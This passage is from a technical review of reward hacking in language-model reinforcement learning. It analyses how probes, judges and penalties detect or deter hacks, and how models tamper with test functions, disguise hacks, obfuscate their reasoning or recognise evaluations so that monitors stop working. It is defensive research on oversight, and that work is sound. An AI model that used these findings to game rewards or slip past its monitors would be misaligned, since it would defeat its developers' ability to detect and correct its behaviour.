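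The penalty needed to deter open misbehaviour depends on *q* − *f*. Both rates fell, but *f* fell further. The probe flagged about 60% of responses at first and almost none at the end, and the difference rose from about 0.29 to 0.48. For a model that solves 20% of problems, the relative penalty needed would have fallen from about 2.8 to 1.7. The probe may therefore have become slightly better at deterring open misbehaviour, although it became much worse at detecting it. The relative penalty in that run was 1, below both figures, so a hack that appeared later could still have increased expected reward.

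This was a single run, and its drift was about half of what Wong and colleagues typically saw in runs with hacking. They call the case concerning because the model's output looked no different, and they recommend tracking drift regardless of how the outputs look.

### Behavioural tests kept out of training

The most direct check is to measure the behaviour with tests whose results do not affect the reward. Zhou and Tao used held-out tests, and Wong and colleagues renamed the test function. If a developer adds such a test to the reward, the model can learn to satisfy it too, and the developer then needs another check.

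Finding no hacks in a sample only puts an upper limit on the hack rate, and a small sample leaves that limit high. If a random sample of 128 responses contains no hacks, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. With 768 responses and no hacks, the limit is about 0.4%. Qwen3-4B attempted hacks in 0.09% of responses before training, and it would take about 3,300 responses without a hack to show that a trained model's rate was below that. A low limit can still allow many hacks when the model is widely used, since 0.4% of a million responses is 4,000.

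For tasks without automatic tests, people can closely examine a random sample of responses. The sample should include responses that the monitor did not flag, because any successfully hidden misbehaviour would be among them. Reviewing only flagged responses lets people estimate false positives, but not how much misbehaviour the monitor misses.

Outside organisations can run behavioural tests too. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* describes a benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI safety and security start-up, that records how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 had 4.1% and several other models had rates of 10% or more. The benchmark measures cheating without relying on the developer's monitor, but it covers only the kinds of cheating its scenarios allow.

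A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. The blogger thezvi notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's model shows much more awareness of being evaluated than its predecessors, and that the effect on its results is unclear. This is less of a problem for tests that look like ordinary training problems, as the held-out tests in these coding environments did, than for purpose-built scenarios.

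### Measuring the detection rate again

Behavioural tests also let researchers update *d*, the unknown in the formula for the share of misbehaving responses. For example, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) sampled four responses to each of 192 held-out programming problems and used held-out tests to label the hacks. It then measured the share of hacks that a frozen monitor flagged from the written reasoning alone, and the false-positive rate on the remaining responses. Both rates matter because some of the paper's training settings raised the detection rate but also produced substantially more false flags.

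This method needs enough hacks to count. In Zhou and Tao's run with the least hacking, only 12 of 128 responses (9.4%) were hacks, so one response more or less would shift the estimated detection rate by about eight percentage points. If the model has stopped hacking, the rate can't be estimated this way.

Saved hacks from earlier runs fill that gap, as they did for the loose probe. But hacks from a run without a monitor are undisguised, so they measure *q*. A monitor could catch all of them and still miss every hack the current model writes. If the current model does produce hacks, those are a better guide to *q_d*. A much lower detection rate on these new hacks than on the saved ones is good evidence of disguise.

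### A second monitor that never affects the reward

Behavioural tests often take too many resources to run on every response. A second monitor takes fewer and can serve as a check, provided that its scores stay out of the reward. According to a passage that thezvi quotes from Google's report, the company avoids training against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal, so that the written reasoning stays informative. It uses what the monitors find to harden its training environments.

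A monitor held back from training can still lose accuracy. Wong and colleagues took the first three runs with their usual judge, whose accuracy fell by 43%, and scored the same responses with three held-back judges. The accuracy of these judges fell by 34%, 33% and 30%. The intervals are wide (12% to 48% for the last), and they suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might have lost less accuracy. Still, on these estimates, switching to a different language model avoided only about a quarter of the loss. Two judges that read the same text with the same prompt are likely to share weaknesses.

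A monitor that relies on different evidence can catch misbehaviour that another monitor misses. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, an activation monitor flagged 96% of the shortcuts that a text classifier no longer caught.

Zhou and Tao report a similar result but don't emphasise it. They rescored the final responses with their probe, this time reading it at the position where it had worked. When they used activations from each trained model, the average scores of the hacking runs overlapped with those of the other runs, and they conclude that the scores don't identify behaviour. But when they passed the same text through a frozen model from the run without a monitor, the averages did not overlap. All seven hacking runs averaged between 0.32 and 0.75, and the three runs with less hacking averaged between 0.10 and 0.25.

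Ten runs are too few to set a cut-off, and the narrow gap between 0.25 and 0.32 would be easy to miss without knowing the answer in advance. The lowest hacking average came from a model trained with the probe penalty. The gap was much wider among the six models trained against the other two monitors, where hacking runs averaged 0.56 or above. A probe on a frozen model is worth the extra computation, because training can change the text the frozen model receives but not the activations that a given text produces in it.

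A model's written reasoning may lose its value as a check on misbehaviour even when the penalty applies only to the final answer. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports small experiments in which penalising a property of the output also removed it from the reasoning, even where it was relevant to the task. For example, when the output was penalised for admitting a certain form of cheating, the reasoning stopped mentioning the cheating too.

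Developers can also make a second monitor less reliable as a check without training on it. If they repeat a run with new seeds until the monitor reports no misbehaviour, they select for models that behave well and also for models whose misbehaviour the monitor misses. A behavioural test guards against the second possibility if developers use it only once, on the chosen model.

### Tracking drift during the run

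If the monitor is a probe, the developer can measure representation drift at regular intervals. Growing drift is a warning that the probe's scores no longer mean what they did, even if no hack has appeared. Drift tended to be greater in runs where the penalty made up more of the reward, though the correlation was weak.

Wong and colleagues fitted probes on the same data at five layers of the model and used only one of them in the penalty. After training, drift was large at that probe's layer, smaller at a nearby layer, absent at a much earlier one and slightly positive at two later ones. This suggests that fitting extra probes at distant layers is a useful precaution that takes little extra work. They can show whether a drop in score is local to the monitored layer, as one would expect if the penalty caused it, and they may remain usable after the probe used in the penalty has degraded.

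Drift alone doesn't prove that a model evaded its monitor. In five-point run 3 of Zhou and Tao, the probe's average score for the final responses was 0.61 when the frozen model processed them and 0.25 when the trained model did, even though that run's penalty didn't use the probe. A monitor can also stop working without drift, because the model may have changed what it writes.

The timing of these changes is also informative, but developers can determine it only if they keep records throughout training. Wong and colleagues did, so they could establish that their models first favoured hacks the probe already missed, and that drift appeared only later. Comparing just the first and last models would have revealed both changes but not their order. Zhou and Tao kept neither the intermediate models nor the raw scores from each step, so we can't tell from their study whether the monitor's score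 fell before or after hacking took over.

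## Which other changes can do the work of a larger penalty?

Honest work earns more than disguised misbehaviour when *P* exceeds ((1 − *s*)*R* − *c*) / (*q_d* − *f*). A developer can meet that condition by raising *P* or by changing another term so that a smaller penalty is enough. In the worked example, the penalty must exceed 8.75. Raising the detection rate for disguised misbehaviour from 0.30 to 0.50 halves that threshold, as does raising the honest success rate from 0.35 to 0.64 or the cost of disguise from 0.2 to about 1.1. Eliminating every false flag lowers it to 5.83. Unlike a larger penalty, none of these changes takes more reward from honest responses, but in practice improving one term can make another worse.

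### Lowering the flagging threshold

A lower threshold raises both *q* and *f*, as the table shows for Wong and colleagues' coding probe. The last two columns are multiples of the task reward, for a model that solves 20% of problems.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Penalty needed | Average loss per honest attempt at that penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.13 | 0.008 | 6.56 | 0.05 |
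| Standard | 0.51 | 0.096 | 1.93 | 0.19 |
| Loose | 0.88 | 0.397 | 1.66 | 0.66 |

Loosening the threshold from strict to standard cuts the required penalty by about 70%. Going from standard to loose cuts the penalty by only another 14% and more than triples the loss to honest work, because false flags rise almost as fast as detections.

With the strict threshold, GRPO reinforces the first hacks on hard problems however large the penalty is. These averages don't show that effect, and they make the strict threshold with a very large penalty look best because honest attempts lose so little. Suppose a group of 16 contains one hack and 15 honest failures, none of them flagged by mistake. At any relative penalty above 1, the hack's advantage is +3.87 if the monitor misses it and −3.87 if the monitor catches it. Its average advantage is positive whenever the monitor misses more than half of hacks.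 With the strict probe it is about +2.9, and only a higher detection rate can make it negative.

This fits with how penalties failed when monitors caught few hacks. Wong and colleagues recommend accepting many false flags to get a high detection rate. But their largest penalty was twice the task reward, so they never tried the strict probe with a penalty near the 6.56 the formula requires.

### Training on easier problems

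Easier problems raise *s*. For the usual judge, the required relative penalty falls from 1.25 on the standard problems to 0.97 on the medium set and 0.80 on the easy set. Switching from the standard problems to the easy set therefore helps about as much as raising the penalty by 57%. A penalty equal to the task reward is too small on the standard problems but large enough on the easy set.

Easier problems also reduced hacking without any monitor. All the unmonitored runs on the hard set ended in hacking, compared with 60% on the easy set, where hacking also began about 70 steps later on average. An unmonitored hack always earns the full task reward, so the penalty formula can't explain this difference. Hacks were probably reinforced less on the easy set because more honest answers succeeded, which brought the group's average reward closer to the hack's. In a group of 16 with one hack, three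 correct answers and 12 failures, the hack's advantage is 1.73. With eight correct answers and seven failures, it is 0.88, so the update reinforces the hack about half as strongly.

Training on the easy set might only have delayed hacking, so Wong and colleagues extended the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps. Hacking rates barely changed. Even among runs that ended in hacking, models trained on the easy set solved about 4 percentage points more of the same test problems than models trained on the hard set.

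Problems that the model can't solve need the largest penalty, so replacing them probably helps more than adding easy problems. Easier problems do little to deter a model that attempts every problem and also tampers with the tests. A developer who wants the model to learn hard problems also has to use them eventually. Wong and colleagues suggest a curriculum that gradually gets harder, but they compared only fixed sets of problems.

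### Using a more capable judge

A more capable judge can raise *q_d* even if its detection rate before training is no better. That probably explains why GLM 5.1 gave better results than Qwen3 235B, although both caught the same share of hacks beforehand.

Giving a judge more computation does not reliably substitute for a larger penalty. When Wong and colleagues let the judges reason before scoring, Qwen3 235B became more accurate by the end of training, but GLM 5.1 became less accurate.

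*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also finds that, within a family of models, weaker judges are hacked sooner. It cites work by Kenton and colleagues in which models still learned to hack math verifiers that were more accurate, especially fine-tuned ones. A better judge may therefore delay hacking without preventing it.

A better monitor also can't make up for a penalty that is too small. When Jiang and colleagues used a relative penalty of 1 in their longer runs, replacing the comparison probe with their own monitor raised honest passes from 12.5% to 21.3% of attempts. At a relative penalty of 0.5, their monitor did worse than the probe.

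### Dropping flagged responses

Screening drops flagged responses from the update instead of penalizing them. Wong and colleagues excluded these responses when calculating the group's average and spread and set their advantage to zero, but still applied the KL term to them.

With probes, screening prevented representation drift completely. One plausible reason is that a false flag no longer lowers a response's reward, so nothing in a group of honest failures teaches the model to lower its probe score. Hacks that the probe had missed from the beginning still took over. With judges, screening had no benefit over penalties.

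A dropped response has the same effect on the model as one that earns the average reward of the remaining responses. Suppose a group contains four correct answers, six honest failures and six flagged hacks. Screening drops the hacks, and the remaining ten responses have an average reward of 1.7. Correct answers then have an advantage of +1.22, failures −0.82 and hacks zero. In this group, screening acts like a penalty of 1.8, or 0.6 times the task reward, and the developer can't make it stronger. It discourages honest failures but not hacks, so on a hard problem the model can still do better by hacking than by trying and failing.

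Hacking still emerged in four of ten runs by Wong and colleagues, even though they used perfect labels to exclude every response labeled a hack from the update. This is partly because their labels didn't count a replaced test function as a hack if the program was correct. Such responses stayed in the training data and earned the full reward, so training reinforced the tampering along with the solution. Failed attempts to tamper also stayed in the data.

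Once the model routinely replaced the test function, its response to every problem it couldn't solve was a hack. Screening dropped those responses without discouraging them. A penalty would have made them less likely, and would also have somewhat discouraged replacing the test function, which the model did even when its program was correct.

Labelling every replaced test function as misbehaviour would close this gap. Wong and colleagues took a rougher approach in their later designs, pairing screening with a loose threshold so that the monitor would also catch many attempted hacks. But heavy screening leaves fewer responses to learn from and more groups in which all the remaining rewards are equal.

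### Combining the changes

Wong and colleagues then combined these changes in two designs, one with a probe and one with a judge, and tested them on their medical and biography tasks. Both designs used a lower threshold and easier problems. The probe design also replaced the penalty with screening, while the judge design kept the penalty and used a stronger judge. The table shows the change in the hacking rate, in percentage points, compared with training without a monitor.

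| Task and monitor | Original penalty | Combined design |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat, probe | No reduction | −22.4 |
| Medical chat, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 |
| Biographies, probe | No reduction | −9 |
| Biographies, judge | No reduction | −86.2 |

In the medical task, both designs brought hacking down to the level of models trained without the flaw. Performance fell by 1.2 points with the probe and not at all with the judge. Removing one change at a time showed that each helped.

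The biography results were much less even. The judge design suppressed hacking and stopped models from inventing facts wholesale, with most of the improvement coming from the lower threshold and stronger judge. Wikipedia supported an average of 32% of the claims in the resulting biographies, up from 11% without a monitor but below the 49% achieved by models trained on a reward without the flaw.

The probe design barely worked on biographies, apparently because the probe detected hacks poorly during training. On data collected beforehand, it caught 68% of hacks and wrongly flagged 32% of other biographies, but it caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during training. If its false-positive rate stayed near 32%, it flagged hacks no more often than honest work, so no penalty of any size could have made honesty earn more reward than hacking. Screening and the easier set of people slightly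 increased hacking in this case.

### Updating what the monitor penalises

A monitor with a fixed description of misbehaviour can miss new kinds of misbehaviour as the model changes. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) keep the penalty the same size and update the list of behaviours it applies to.

Researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model on clinical counselling and creative writing, where no program can check the answer. The task reward came from a preference reward model, a network trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. These reward models are easy to hack because they also reward superficial habits that happen to go with good answers.

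Every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent responses along with their scores. It looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour and writes a description of at most one new habit to penalise. The habit must appear in responses to at least two prompts, and a further check rejects descriptions that overlap with existing ones. A smaller judge then tests every new response against the whole list:

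total reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of listed habits found

If none of the sampled responses still shows a habit, its penalty is removed. All of this happens while training continues.

The table compares the results with training on the reward model alone. Both benchmarks are separate from the reward. The final scores are averages over the last 50 of 200 steps.

| Task and measure | Reward model alone | With evolving penalties |
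|---|---|---|
| Counselling benchmark, best (scale of 1 to 6) | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counselling benchmark, final | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Counselling, reward model's final score | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Writing benchmark, best (scale of 0 to 100) | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Writing benchmark, final | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Writing, reward model's final score | 12.19 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. About 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. With evolving penalties, replies beginning with "Okay" also spread at first, and declined only after a penalty explicitly covered them.

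GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and judged the benchmarks, which could have biased the comparison. When Baldo and colleagues had two other models rate the counselling conversations again, the advantage at the end of training was at least as large.

In the formula, this method raises *q_d* again whenever the model finds a habit that the judge doesn't yet penalise. Repairing the reward model once was less effective. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 examples of the discovered habits to the reward model's original 30,000 training examples and trained a new policy against the repaired version. The new policy hacked that version too, mostly through different habits.

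Baldo and colleagues compared a weight of 0.5 only with no penalties, so their study gives little guidance on how large the penalties should be. The 0.5 can't be converted into a relative penalty without knowing how much each habit raised the score. The weight does matter here, because their version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which would cancel it. The method also finds only habits that another model can recognise in a small sample of responses, so a rare or well-disguised hack could stay off the list indefinitely.

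*IR³* (2026) proposes the opposite, keeping the description of hacking fixed and adjusting the weight of the penalty. The weight rises when estimated hacking exceeds a ceiling and falls when the estimate is below it. But if the model learned to disguise its hacks, the estimate would fall, and so would the penalty.

### Keeping the monitor out of the reward

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) designed a test in which raising the penalty could not help. They trained Qwen3-8B on Countdown puzzles with a monitor that caught every hack of one kind and none of any other. For the other kinds, *q_d* is zero, so the penalty never reduces their reward.

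With a penalty, the model stopped using the kind of hack the monitor caught and used an undetected kind in about 26% of responses. Results were similar at every penalty size tested. A developer who chose among the trained models using only the task reward and the monitor's flags would have picked one that hacked 28% of the time.

Their alternative adds two small sets of new parameters to the model. Unflagged responses update both sets, but flagged responses update only one, which is meant to absorb the hacking. The developer deletes that set after training. Flags don't change any response's reward, so the model gains nothing by avoiding them. In most set-ups, Ward and colleagues also trained the model part of the time with the removable set switched off, so that the model would work properly without it.

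After the deletion, the model hacked in 1.6% of responses, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. It solved 79% of puzzles in a version without the flaw, up from 60%. This worked partly because the model kept using the detectable hack during training. That hack already earned the full reward, so undetected kinds offered no advantage and never spread.

Ward and colleagues chose tasks in which penalties were known to fail, so their comparison doesn't show how often penalties fail elsewhere. Their monitors were simple rules, not language models or probes. In six smaller tasks, both penalties and screening left high rates of undetected hacking. Routing left less, but the model often learned the intended task less well than it did with a penalty. In one variant, the model hacked so consistently that it produced no honest answers to learn from, and a penalty worked slightly better because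 it gave the model an incentive to try some.

### Giving the model fewer chances to hack

Developers can also reduce hacking by fixing the training environments before a monitor has anything to flag. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a large training project whose developers used agents to search for hacks in the environments, then fixed the flaws over several rounds. During training, they set the reward for confirmed hacks to zero before calculating each group's advantages. This resembles a relative penalty of 1 that applies only to confirmed cases. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of responses throughout, but this figure excludes any hacks the grader didn't recognise.

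Another approach is to change the starting model. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the model had learned to hack from a few of the worked examples in its earlier supervised training. When the researchers removed those examples and repeated the reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero without any penalty, and the model learned to solve about 78% of puzzles. Removing examples requires accurate labels only once, for a fixed set, whereas a penalty requires them for every response during training.

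*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* adds a KL term that applies only to the prompt, without changing the reward or the environment. The term keeps the model's token predictions on the task description close to those of the original model and leaves the response unconstrained. In three tasks where ordinary training led to hacking rates of up to 100%, the method kept the rates below 3%, with accuracy as good or better. It needs no monitor, so there are no flags for the model to learn to avoid.
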